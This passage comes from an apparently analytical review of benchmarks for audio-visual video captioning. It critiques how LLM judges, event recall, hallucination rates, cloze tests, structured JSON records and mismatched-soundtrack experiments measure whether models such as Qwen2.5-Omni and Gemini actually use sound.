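This answer is reasonable for plain errors. Reviewers probably find it harder to notice what a fluent draft leaves out, but a missing detail should matter little because the visual prompt accepts high-level descriptions. Padding is a more visible problem. The reference for a clip of a cathedral ends by praising its "historical significance and architectural beauty", and the judge has to decide whether a caption without this remark is incomplete. The black bird from the earlier example has its beak open "as if singing or calling out", which is a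 guess about sound in a description of the picture.

The judge, Qwen3-32B, may also be biased towards Qwen2.5-Omni, the main model in the experiments, because both come from the same family. Language models can favour text that resembles their own, and *UniVBench* (2026), a benchmark for video generation and captioning, acknowledges this self-preference as a source of bias when the same models produce and judge the output. The effect may be weaker between two related models. Selvakumar and colleagues don't discuss it. Their human study offers some reassurance, but an overall correlation wouldn't reveal modestly inflated scores for one family.

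The bias would matter most in a ranking of models from different developers. The main finding instead compares Qwen2.5-Omni's scores on two kinds of clip, and a bias toward Qwen's style should raise both. Rescoring the same captions with a judge from another developer would take little effort and resolve most of the remaining doubt.

### UGC-VideoCap and ratings of the whole caption

In the other common design, a judge rates a long caption as a whole. *UGC-VideoCaptioner* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of this kind, UGC-VideoCap, built from 1,000 TikTok videos. Each is under a minute long and has at least five seconds of meaningful sound. For each video, annotators described the sound alone, then the picture alone, and then both together. Two reviewers checked the work in batches of 50 videos and sent back any batch with errors in more than 3% of its annotations. These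 references are much fuller than those of AudioCaps, and people wrote them for both modalities, which avoids the mix of human sentences and GPT-4.1 drafts.

In the procedure *AVSCap* describes, GPT-4o rates each caption from 1 to 5 for its visual content, audio content and details, and the ratings are then converted to a common scale. The published scores look like average ratings multiplied by 20. If so, the lowest possible score is 20 instead of zero, and a score of 58 corresponds to an average rating of 2.9, slightly below the midpoint of 3.

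Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 74.2 for sound and 78.8 for the picture. MiniCPM-o 2.6 had the largest gap, with 46.0 for sound and 70.4 for the picture. Wu and colleagues conclude that most models rely more on the picture than on the sound when captioning. The scores fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because a model may use the soundtrack fully and still describe it less well, or the judge may rate audio more strictly.

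Wu and colleagues used a similar rating to train their own captioner, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. A caption with hallucinated content that "clearly contradicts" the reference could score at most 2 out of 5. In principle this is better than penalising everything the reference leaves out, since mentioning wind in a moving car doesn't contradict a reference that omits it. But the rule's own examples include "non-existent" sounds, and a judge that can't hear the video may still treat a sound as non-existent because the reference doesn't mention it.

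A year later, *AVSCap* ran some of the same models on the benchmark again, which allows a rare check on how stable such ratings are:

| Model | Sound, 2025 | Sound, 2026 | Picture, 2025 | Picture, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8 | 69.5 | 75.8 | 74.7 |
| UGC-VideoCaptioner-3B | 62.4 | 61.4 | 59.4 | 58.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 46.0 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 57.6 | 46.9 | 59.4 | 66.1 |

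The scores of Gemini and of Wu and colleagues' own captioner hardly changed. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the average over all three ratings also hardly changed, going from 58.0 to 57.7, but the gap between picture and sound grew from about 2 points to 19. This model therefore describes sights and sounds about equally well according to the earlier results, but has a strong visual bias according to the later ones.

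*OmniCapBench* found that whole-caption ratings can shift a great deal with the choice of judge, but a different judge should have changed Gemini's scores too. A difference in the captioning prompt or in the settings for running the open models seems a more likely cause. This can't be checked from the ratings, because a score of 46.9 does not show which sounds the captions missed.

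## Scoring a caption by the separate facts it contains

To find out which sounds a caption missed, testers can break the reference into short factual statements and check the caption for each one. Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 use versions of this method. All of them detect omissions, but they treat invented sounds very differently.

### Event recall in AVSCapBench

*AVSCap* introduced AVSCapBench in July 2026. The benchmark has 1,226 clips of 30 to 120 seconds, all with speech, music and sound effects. GPT-5 split each human-written reference caption into visual events, audio events and linked events, which tie a sight to a sound. In one clip, a whiteboard animation, a hand sketching with a grey marker is a visual event, the marker's squeak is an audio event, and the squeak accompanying the sketching is a linked event.

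The model under test writes a caption, and Gemini 3.1 Pro decides for each event whether the caption covers it. Event recall is the share of events covered:

$$\text{Recall}_{\text{type}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{type}}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{type}}} h(e, \hat{C})$$

$\mathcal{E}_{\text{type}}$ is the list of events of one type, $\hat{C}$ is the caption, and $h$ is 1 if the judge finds the event in the caption and 0 if not. The total score pools the three lists, so a type with more events has more weight. The published scores are consistent with a mix of roughly 45% visual, 30% audio and 25% linked events.

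A clip with 20 events would then have nine visual, six audio and five linked ones. Suppose a caption covers six visual events, three audio and one linked. Its recall is 67% for visual events, 50% for audio and 20% for linked, and its total is 10 out of 20, or 50%. If the caption also mentions five sounds that aren't in the clip, the total is still 50%, because the formula has no term for them. If a sixth guess happens to be right, the total rises to 55%. A model therefore can't lose points by listing every sound the scene might contain. A model with no audio input could reach 45% by covering the nine visual events.

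The judge works only from text, and under its instructions, whether a caption covers an audio event depends partly on wording. "A dog barks" counts, but "a dog opens its mouth" doesn't. "An explosion" is a borderline miss unless the caption calls it loud or mentions its sound.

These are the recall scores of five models, in percent:

| Model | Visual | Speech | Music | Sound effects | Linked | Total |
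|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4 | 79.8 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 48.9 | 61.0 |
| AVSCap-7B | 59.3 | 69.5 | 40.4 | 30.8 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| AVoCaDO | 50.6 | 70.4 | 38.7 | 19.3 | 29.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 41.9 | 49.1 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 16.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.8 | 13.9 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 21.5 |

The most useful scores are those split by type of sound. Gemini 3 Pro's captions covered 80% of the speech but only 28% of the sound effects, which would include a siren. Its recall for all audio events is 71%, close to the speech figure, so speech must make up most of the events. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B covered about 14% of audio events, yet it scored between 46.9 and 57.6 for sound on UGC-VideoCap. The clips and the scale differ, but few readers would guess from a score of 50 that the captions leave out most of the sounds.

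The pooled total can hide differences between models as much as a whole-caption rating does. Two open-weight models, ARC-Hunyuan-Video and HumanOmniV2, have almost the same total (14.5 and 14.1), but ARC-Hunyuan-Video covered 11.4% of audio events and HumanOmniV2 only 4.4%.

#### A captioner trained on nearly the same measure

AVSCap-7B comes from the same paper as the benchmark, and its training closely resembles the test. Its developers first trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on captions that Gemini 3 Flash wrote, using connecting words such as "while" and "accompanied by" and tags such as "(SFX)" after each sound effect. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several captions and training favours those with the highest reward. One of the three rewards was recall of linked events, calculated with the same formula as in the benchmark, with GPT-5 as the judge.

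That reward probably isn't the main reason for the model's lead on linked events. It already scored 54.3 on them after the first stage, up from 7.0 for the original Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and finished at 57.7. The style of the training captions may matter more. Under the judge's instructions, a sound tag placed directly after a visual sentence counts as a link, and AVSCap-7B writes such tags throughout. Gemini 3 Pro covered more of the audio events overall (71.3% against 64.3%), so its lower score for linked events could partly reflect how it arranges its sentences. AVSCap-7B also does well on tests that use other measures, including UGC-VideoCap, where it scored 82.4 against 81.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. It is clearly a strong captioner, but the benchmark is weak evidence that it relates sights to sounds better than Gemini does.

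#### What 94% agreement means

To check the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, people made the same yes-or-no decisions for 200 videos. Its decisions matched theirs on 94% of events (97% of visual, 95% of audio and 91% of linked events). This measure compares individual decisions, so a judge that was consistently too harsh would score badly, even though its ratings could still correlate well with people's.

Plain agreement is easier to reach when nearly all the answers are the same, however. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

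$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c}$$

$A$ is the observed agreement and $A_c$ is the agreement expected by chance. If people and the judge each find 60% of events covered, roughly Gemini 3 Pro's level, then $A_c = 0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, and an agreement of 0.94 gives a kappa of 0.88. If they each find only 15% covered, $A_c$ is 0.745 and kappa falls to 0.76. Both values are good. The reported 91% agreement on linked events is more doubtful, since the weakest models cover fewer than 5% of them. On those models' captions, a judge that always answered "no" would agree with people more than 95% of the time. *AVSCap* doesn't specify whose captions the 200-video check used, so it's unclear how much this matters.

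Three different judge models also ranked three weak captioners in the same order, although the highest and lowest totals differed by only about a point.

### Missing and invented events in video-SALMONN 2

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *video-SALMONN 2*, had already used a measure that counts inventions. Their test set has 483 videos with human-written captions covering picture and sound. GPT-4o broke the captions into events, and people refined the lists. GPT-3.5 then compares a model's caption with the list and identifies the reference events that the caption leaves out, the reference events that it describes wrongly, and the events in the caption that aren't on the list. If there are $M$, $W$ and $X$ of these, and $N$ events on the list, then

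$$\text{Miss} = \frac{M}{N}, \qquad \text{Hall} = \frac{W + X}{N}$$

The total error rate is the sum of the two.

The caption in the earlier example covered 10 of 20 events. If it left out eight of the others and got two wrong, its missing rate is 40% and its hallucination rate is 10%. Adding five invented sounds would raise the hallucination rate to 35% and the total error from 50% to 75%, but would not change event recall.

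The denominator of the hallucination rate is the length of the reference list, not the length of the caption, so a model that writes little can have a low rate even if much of what it writes is wrong. VideoLLaMA 2 had the lowest hallucination rate of the ten models, at 8.9%, but missed 56.8% of the events. If each caption makes about one claim per event, between 17% and 21% of VideoLLaMA 2's claims were false. Tang and colleagues' own model, video-SALMONN 2, had a higher hallucination rate, at 12.9%, but missed only 10.0% of the events. By the same calculation, 13% to 14% of its claims were false, so its individual claims were more reliable than VideoLLaMA 2's.

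| Model | Input | Missing | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| video-SALMONN 2 | picture and sound | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | picture only | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | picture and sound | 21.8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | picture only | 21.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | picture and sound | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | picture and sound | 56.8% | 8.9% |

The bigger problem for testing how models use sound is that the rates combine visual and audio events. GPT-4o received no sound and still had the second-lowest total error. Qwen2.5-VL, also without sound, beat Qwen2.5-Omni on both rates. Tang and colleagues remark that Qwen2.5-Omni's captions often leave out speech and other sounds, but the scores don't show this. Separate rates would be easy to add, since the reference list already exists.

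Tang and colleagues also used this measure to train their model. For each training video, the model wrote two captions, GPT-3.5 scored both, and the one with fewer errors became the preferred caption. Direct preference optimisation then made the model more likely to write captions like the preferred one and less likely to write captions like the other. Total error fell from 50.7% for the picture-only model they started with to 22.9% after all the training.

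A model trained and tested with the same judge may learn that judge's habits, and results on AVSCapBench suggest that the resulting scores are too high. A 7B model listed as video-SALMONN 2 missed 61% of visual events and 63% of audio events on AVSCapBench, but only 10% of events on its own test set. Some of that gap must come from differences between the benchmarks, because Qwen2.5-Omni, which wasn't trained on either measure, missed 78% of events on AVSCapBench and 26% on the video-SALMONN 2 test set. AVSCapBench has longer clips, requires the exact content of speech and adds linked events. Recall percentages from different event lists therefore aren't comparable, even when recall appears to be defined the same way.

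### Longer captions and more mistakes

Tang and colleagues' captioner developed from an earlier project, *Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning using Multi-Round Preference Optimization* (2024), which used the same missing and hallucination rates, plus a repetition rate. The paper noted that short captions had high missing rates and low hallucination rates, and that hallucination increased with length.

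Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Captioner*, let Gemini 2.5 Pro write captions of any length and compared them by word count. Longer captions captured more fine details, but a larger share of the details they included was wrong. If that share does rise with length, the extra room for errors can't fully explain it. The model may add lower-confidence details as it keeps writing. But the researchers did not assign lengths at random, and Gemini may write more about crowded or confusing videos, which would be harder to describe correctly at any length. The study also covers only one model.

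The effect seems avoidable when a caption gets longer through extra checking rather than because the model keeps writing. Ma and colleagues built a pipeline in which a language model questions separate observers about a clip, using tools such as speech and text recognition, and cross-checks their answers. With more questions, the captions gained correct details and the error rate fell, though it stopped improving after five or six questions.

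Comparing two captioners on coverage or accuracy alone partly measures caption length, because longer captions tend to score better on event recall but worse on raw hallucination rate.

### Omni-Cloze and the "Not Given" option

Ma and colleagues' benchmark, Omni-Cloze, separates omissions from errors in another way. It has 2,320 clips, averaging about 34 seconds, each with a description of roughly 445 words. Each description has 30 blanks, and the answer options for each blank are one right answer, three plausible wrong ones and "Not Given". About a third of the blanks concern sound, half the picture, and the rest need both.

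The model under test writes a free caption without access to the passage, and a separate language model then fills in all 30 blanks using only that caption. Suppose one blank is for a sound from outside the frame, with a siren as the right answer and a drill among the wrong ones. If the caption includes the siren, the blank is correct. If it includes a drill instead, the answer counts as a hallucination. If it includes no such sound, the answer should be "Not Given", which counts as an omission. Filling all the blanks takes one call to the language model, while VDC, an earlier benchmark for the picture alone, needs 38 calls per caption.

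This table shows the three outcomes as percentages of all blanks. The last column, which can be worked out from the others, excludes blanks marked "Not Given".

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not given | Wrong among blanks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Captioner | 56.4 | 10.4 | 33.2 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6 | 5.2 | 51.1 | 11% |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 39.5 | 6.0 | 54.5 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 16.6 | 2.5 | 80.9 | 13% |
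| VideoLLaMA 2 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 92.0 | 18% |
| video-SALMONN | 3.3 | 1.3 | 95.5 | 28% |

The share of wrong answers falls almost steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, from 10.4% to 1.3%, which looks like the length effect again. But the last column shows that the original video-SALMONN, which makes the fewest errors overall, makes the most per blank answered. Across these models, hallucination rises mostly because they say more, rather than because what they say is less accurate.

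On the blanks about sound, 83.2% of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers were "Not Given", 14.1% were right and 2.7% were wrong, so when its captions fell short on sound, they had nearly always left the detail out. When Ma and colleagues tested the same model as an audio-only captioner, it got 25.8% right on the audio part of the benchmark. The model may have attended less to sound when it also had visual input, or a caption covering only one modality may have had more room for details about sound. The pattern isn't general, since Gemini 2.0 Flash got 20.0% right from sound alone and 31.7% with both inputs.

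When a caption contains little, the language model that fills in the blanks evidently tends to choose "Not Given" instead of guessing. With captions from the original video-SALMONN, it got only 3.3% of blanks right, far below the 25% that guessing among the four real options would produce. Hints in the surrounding passage may still help it fill in some blanks.

A more serious gap is that a caption can invent a whole event without penalty. If it mentions thunder and no blank concerns the weather, the score doesn't change. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Omni-Cloze catches wrong information about details in the passage but can't reliably measure content unrelated to the clip, partly because a detail that seems invented may be real but missing from the reference. The 2.7% hallucination rate for Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions of sound is therefore a lower limit on how often it makes things up.

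#### The comparison with human preferences

Ma and colleagues checked the benchmark against human judgments. They asked annotators to pick the more detailed caption in each of 500 pairs, where both captions described the same clip. The captions came from seven models. They converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Omni-Cloze accuracy correlated with the ratings at 0.91, compared with 0.86 for VDC and 0.83 for Tang and colleagues' test set.

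That supports Omni-Cloze as a measure of detail, but doesn't show that it is better than the other two. With only seven models, the true value behind a correlation of 0.91 could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.99. The annotators also judged captions on detail, not truth, so they could have preferred a detailed caption full of inventions. The check doesn't test how well the benchmark separates errors from omissions, which is its most distinctive feature.

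### Answering questions from the caption alone

A tester can reuse an existing benchmark's questions instead of writing new blanks. The model being tested writes a caption of the video before seeing any question, and a language model then answers the questions using only the caption.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions from Video-MME, a large multiple-choice benchmark about videos, using only models' captions. It answered 52.7% correctly from Qwen2.5-Omni's captions, while Qwen2.5-Omni scored 64.3% when it answered from the video directly. GPT-4o's own score fell from 71.9% with the video to 64.3% with its captions. This is a rare measurement of what captions leave out. Even with GPT-4o answering, Qwen2.5-Omni's captions lost nearly 12 points because they omitted information the model could use when asked about it directly. The loss was only 1.5 points (67.4% to 65.9%) for video-SALMONN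 2, whose training rewarded complete captions, though GPT-4o is a stronger model and may have made up for some missing content.

The method has a hidden weakness, which becomes visible when two papers apply it to the same benchmark. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the Daily-Omni questions, and *AVSCap* used Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Captions by | GPT-4o answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro answers |
|---|---|---|
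| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6% | 60.2% |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 59.7% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.9% | 13.4% |

The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A score of 13.4% means Gemini must often have given no valid answer when the caption didn't contain the information, even though it was told to answer with a letter. GPT-4o presumably guessed, with help from the wording of the questions. Hu and colleagues found that two recent models could consistently answer 28.4% of the Daily-Omni questions without any clip. A score of 47.9% may therefore depend more on the questions than on the captions. The two papers may also have used different captioning instructions, which could explain part of the gap.

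Both sets of scores put the three captioners in the same order, so the method can still rank them. To show how much information a caption contains, a tester would also need to report the score for an empty caption, or add a "Not Given" option as Omni-Cloze does. Many questions don't depend on sound, so the method tests the use of audio only if the tester selects questions that do.

### OmniCapBench and the structured record

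The methods described so far start with free prose and use a language model to extract the facts. *OmniCapBench*, from October 2026, requires the model under test to list the facts itself. The model must return a three-part record in JSON, a standard data format. One part lists the entities (people, objects and places) and gives each an identifier, such as PERSON_1. Another lists the sounds, with start and end times and the exact words of any speech. The last divides the video into camera shots and states which people, objects and sounds belong to each. The references for the 786 videos contain 5,818 entities, 11,419 shots and 6,537 sound events. Several AI models drafted the references, programs checked their format, and people corrected them.

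Scoring starts with fixed rules. A program discards anything impossible, such as a sound that ends before it begins or a shot that refers to an undefined person. It then pairs the remaining items with those in the reference. A line of dialogue needs a word error rate of at most 50%. For shots and other sounds, what counts is temporal overlap:

$$\text{tIoU} = \frac{\text{time covered by both}}{\text{time covered by either}}$$

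Shots need at least 0.30 and non-speech sounds at least 0.20. A language model helps pair the people, objects and places by their descriptions.

A language model judges the content only after this step, one pair at a time. In one example, the reference describes a hedge trimmer buzzing as it dips into bushes, with faint outdoor noise in the background. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output described the buzzing and cutting sound of a trimmer in use. The judge gave it 3 out of 5 for coverage, because it omitted the background noise, and 5 out of 5 for accuracy.

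For sounds, shots and entities, the main score is F1, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of the model's items that have a match in the reference:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Invented sounds have no match in the reference, so they lower precision and F1, as do real sounds that the reference lacks. The paper is inconsistent about this: unmatched events carry no penalty under its scoring policy, but it also reports an event precision of 67.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

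| Model | Shots found | Entities tracked across shots | Sound events found | Sounds linked to the right shot | Non-speech sounds described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2 | 34.4 | 63.3 | 51.5 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 71.3 | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.2 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 50.0 | 9.9 | 41.7 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.3 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

The score for sound events found can count a misidentified sound as found, because the program pairs non-speech sounds by time alone. Suppose a siren lasts from second 10 to second 16, and the model lists engine noise from second 12 to second 20. The two overlap for 4 of the 10 seconds they span together, so the overlap is 0.4 and the siren counts as found. The mistake shows up only in the last column. This has a limited effect on the overall score because most of the events are dialogue, which the program matches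 by words. But the last column is the better measure for sound effects, which matter most for testing whether a model uses the soundtrack.

Some of the links that models miss may reflect poor timing or a failure to list every overlap, although *OmniCapBench* treats the low link scores as a sign that models process picture and sound separately. The instructions define a link by time, so the model must list a sound under every shot it overlaps, even partly. A short program could fill in such links from the start and end times, without any understanding of what caused the sound. For example, one ten-second clip about beekeeping has five shots, with speech throughout and a mechanical whirring during the fourth. A complete answer has six links, five for the speech and one for the whirring. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave all of them except the one for the whirring, for an F1 of 0.91.

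#### How much depends on the judge

*OmniCapBench* scored the same model outputs with a weak judge (Qwen3.6-27B), a middling one (GPT-4o) and a strong one (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The structured scores were 56.8, 58.2 and 57.6, a range of 1.4 points. With fill-in-the-blank scoring in the style of Omni-Cloze, they were 61.2, 53.5 and 56.6, a range of 7.7 points. Whole-caption ratings varied by almost 23 points.

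This is good evidence that breaking up the task makes scores more stable, and it casts some doubt on Ma and colleagues' description of Omni-Cloze as stable. But part of the structured score comes from fixed rules, which give the same result with any judge, so some of its stability is guaranteed. The published figures are also averages, and a lenient judge might raise every model's score without changing their ranking.

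For a comparison with people, *OmniCapBench* took two pairs of models and 200 videos on which older caption scores were nearly tied. The table shows how often each method preferred the newer or larger model:

| Pair | Older caption scores | Structured scores | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash over Qwen3-Omni | 47.8% | 62.5% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus over Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 58.3% | 78.6% | 70.1% |

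The structured scores, which the paper describes as perfectly aligned with people, pick the same winner as people do both times, but they are 16 points too low for one pair and 8 points too high for the other. The averages come close partly because these errors offset each other. The choice of videos also puts the older scores at a disadvantage. If a tester selects cases where one method shows no difference, almost any other informative method will do better on them.

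A check of the matching thresholds is more convincing. Raising the required overlap for shots from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 12 points, but the ranking of the six models hardly changed across all the thresholds tested.

#### The objection about format

A model might describe a clip well in prose but fail to produce a long, valid JSON record with cross-references between its parts. If the program can't read the record, it scores zero on everything. Scores for valid format were 97.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89.0 for Qwen3-Omni-Instruct and 72.1 for MiniCPM-o 2.6, so format is a serious problem mainly for the weakest models.

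*OmniCapBench* tested the objection by letting models write ordinary captions, which a language model without access to the video then converted into records. Format scores rose, but Gemini's score for sound events fell from 63.3 to 40.7, and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct's fell from 41.7 to 12.8. The paper concludes that the captions never contained the missing information.

Gemini's score for finding shots rose from 76.2 to 97.4 after conversion, which calls for caution. A converter given only prose couldn't locate nearly every cut in a video, so it probably received information about the shots from somewhere else. The scores for non-speech sounds are also hard to interpret, because people don't usually put start and end times in a description, and a sound without times can't be matched.

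Dialogue, which makes up about four fifths of the events, doesn't have this problem because the program matches it by words. So the paper is probably right that the free captions left out much of what the models could report. But this also supports the objection, since Gemini listed far more of the sounds when told to make an inventory than it mentioned in its own description. The structured record is a better measure of what a model can report, and a free caption shows what it reports unprompted.

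### The siren scene under each method

For example, the reference for the street scene with the off-screen ambulance might list the car, the woman, the dog and the siren. The caption might cover the first three but mention engine noise and barking instead of the siren.

| Method | Result for this caption | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Event recall | visual 3 of 3, audio 0 of 1 | the engine noise and the barking |
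| Missing and hallucination rates | 25% missing, 50% hallucination | that all the errors concern sound |
| Omni-Cloze | the blank about the siren is "Not Given" or wrong | the barking, unless a blank asks about it |
| OmniCapBench record | the engine noise may match the siren in time and then score badly on content | how the model would describe the scene freely |

The best measure for this caption would report missing and invented events separately for picture and sound, combining event recall's separate scores with the penalty for inventions in Tang and colleagues' rates. Its references would need to be complete enough that it seldom counted a real sound as invented.

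Even that measure would give full credit for a sound guessed from the picture, since all four benchmarks use videos with their original soundtracks. *OmniCapBench* instructs models not to infer sounds from the picture when a video has no audio track, but all 786 of its videos have one, so the benchmark never tests whether models follow that instruction.

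## Asking for only what is seen or only what is heard

Testing whether a model guesses sounds from the picture requires clips where such guesses fail. It also helps to ask about one modality at a time. Selvakumar and colleagues did both, combining aligned and mismatched videos with instructions to describe both modalities, only what is seen, or only what is heard.

### A grid of twelve scores

Three instructions, two kinds of video and two scores per caption (audio fidelity and visual fidelity) make a grid of twelve average scores. A single average is hard to interpret because the judge's scale is so loose. A difference between two averages is more informative, provided that only one thing has changed. These are the most useful comparisons:

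| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference shows | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| aligned to mismatched video | "describe what you hear", audio score | how much the description of the sound depends on a matching picture | the soundtracks in the two sets are equally easy to describe |
| aligned to mismatched video | "describe what you see", visual score | whether an unrelated soundtrack disturbs the description of the picture | the pictures in the two sets are equally easy to describe |
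| joint instruction to "describe what you hear" | mismatched video, audio score | whether the model reports more of the sound when that is all it has to do | the judge doesn't reward a caption just for spending more words on sound |

A comparison between captions can easily change both the soundtrack and the instruction. Selvakumar and colleagues print several captions of a clip that shows a cathedral from the air. VideoLLaMA's caption got a visual score of 0.8 with the original soundtrack of church bells and 0.85 with a soundtrack of three people speaking, but the first caption answered the joint instruction and the second answered "describe what you see". A caption about the picture alone has more room for visual detail, which could have hidden a small loss caused by the new soundtrack.

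The single-modality instructions change the request but not the input, so they can't quite "isolate visual and audio reasoning independently", which is the purpose given in the paper. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) opens with a blindfolded person describing birdsong, but an audio-only instruction is more like asking someone whose eyes are open to report only the sounds.

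The instruction has some effect inside the model. Chen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's attention to a clip when the question was about the picture and when it was about the sound. Attention shifted towards the modality in the question, and more so when picture and sound didn't match, but Chen and colleagues call the shifts relatively weak.

A model that gets a low audio score under "describe what you hear" may still have identified the sound but based its answer on the picture. The score is still useful because people who use these models will rarely black out the video before asking about the sound.

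### How to build a mismatched video

To mismatch sound and picture, Selvakumar and colleagues searched for pairs of clips that were as unlike each other as possible, comparing text descriptions of the clips rather than the clips themselves. Swapping soundtracks at random would produce some accidental matches, such as a video of one dog with the bark of another.

They started with AudioCaps clips, each with five human captions of the sound and a GPT-4.1 description of the picture. A text-embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turned each text into a vector, and they averaged each clip's five sound vectors into one. They computed the cosine similarity between every sound vector and every picture vector, which is high when the two point in similar directions. For $N$ clips, this gives an $N \times N$ table $M$.

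The next step assigns one soundtrack to each picture. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the one-to-one assignment $\pi$ with the lowest total similarity:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} M_{i,\pi(i)}$$

Each soundtrack is used only once, because otherwise an unusual one might be paired with half of the pictures. Repeatedly choosing the least similar remaining pair would also use each soundtrack once, but it can give poor results. Suppose a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.40 with the sound of typing and 0.45 with a siren, while a picture of a cathedral has 0.42 with the typing and 0.60 with the siren. This method would pair the dog with the typing first, leaving the cathedral with the siren, for a total similarity of 1.00. The algorithm would pair the dog with the siren and the cathedral with the typing, for a total of 0.87.

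Selvakumar and colleagues kept the 250 pairs with the lowest similarity, about 0.498, and used FFmpeg to swap their soundtracks. The rest of the set is 250 clips with their original sound. The 0.498 is hard to interpret on its own because embedding models often give unrelated texts similarity scores well above zero, and the paper doesn't report the value for the original pairs.

This method takes few resources and avoids accidental matches better than random swapping. However, it also affects which soundtracks are included. A soundtrack that resembles few pictures is more likely to be kept in the final selection, and such sounds may be easier or harder to describe than average. The printed examples show some pictures in both an aligned and a mismatched version, but the fairest comparison would also use every soundtrack twice, once with its own picture and once with another. Ma and Lin's test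 with music clips does this by combining each picture with each soundtrack.

### Whether the model has reason to discount the soundtrack

One objection to mismatched clips is that they are unnatural. If picture and sound nearly always agree in real video, a soundtrack that contradicts the picture might be a recording error, and a system could reasonably give it less weight.

The objection is stronger for some clips than for others. In one printed example, a dog chases a chicken around a yard while the soundtrack contains only typing in a quiet room, which would not have been recorded in that yard. But the clip of a cathedral with three people speaking could come from a documentary with a voice-over. As Zhang and colleagues point out, speech in real videos is often about things that are out of view or unrelated to the picture. Sounds from outside the frame are also common. Most swapped clips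 are odd because they lack the sound of the visible action, such as the dog running or the guitarist strumming.

Using the picture is also legitimate when a sound is ambiguous. Frying food and rain, for example, can sound alike. Suppose the picture shows a pan on a stove, which makes frying 20 times as likely as rain, and the recording fits rain three times as well as frying. Frying is still the better guess, at odds of 20 to 3. If a tester had secretly swapped in a recording of rain, "frying" would count as an error even though the reasoning was sound. This defence doesn't apply to sounds that are easy to tell apart, such as typing and barking.

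If models discounted the soundtrack because it didn't fit, they should be able to report the mismatch. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could do this, using home videos of mishaps such as falls and skiing crashes with soundtracks swapped in from other videos. The models flagged between 4.9% and 37.3% of the swaps, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 18.3%. Most answers treated the wrong sound as a natural match. MiniCPM-o 4.5 accepted 95.8% of the original clips but failed to flag 95.1% of the swapped ones, so it did no better than a model that ignored the soundtrack.

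This makes justified caution an unlikely explanation for most of the errors, but doesn't rule it out. Wen and colleagues chose replacement sounds that were plausible in themselves, so their swaps were probably harder to notice than the sound of typing in a farmyard. A model might also give less weight to a soundtrack that fits the video badly, without being able to report the mismatch.

Testers can avoid the objection by altering the clips less. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2026) mutes an object that makes a sound in the video and then asks models about it, instead of replacing the soundtrack with an unrelated one. If testers do swap soundtracks, they could have people rate how believable each combination is. If models did as badly on the believable combinations as on the others, the objection would be much weaker.

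### From 60% to 23%

Qwen2.5-Omni's audio fidelity fell from 60% on aligned clips to 23% on mismatched ones. The model tested was probably the small version, with 3 billion parameters, which Selvakumar and colleagues used for most of their experiments. MiniCPM-o 2.6 and VideoLLaMA 2.1 also scored low on mismatched clips, at 22.1% and 34.1%.

These figures probably come from the joint instruction, "describe what you see and hear", not from "describe what you hear". The paper doesn't name an instruction alongside them, but it presents the joint instruction as the general task and introduces the single-modality instructions only for later experiments. The project page by Selvakumar and colleagues also says the task asks models to describe both. The paper's text gives no matching pair of averages for "describe what you hear", so the fall can't show how well the model describes sound alone. The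 model might have mentioned some of the missing sounds if asked.

The size of the fall is also slightly unclear. Going from 60 to 23 is a drop of 37 points, or

$$\frac{60 - 23}{60} \approx 62\%$$

in relative terms, while the paper's introduction gives the relative drop as "up to 56%". Both can't be right for the same scores, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either way, the model lost more than half of its audio fidelity. Chance can't account for that. Each clip's score lies between 0 and 1, so with 250 clips in each group the standard error of the difference is at most about 4.5 points.

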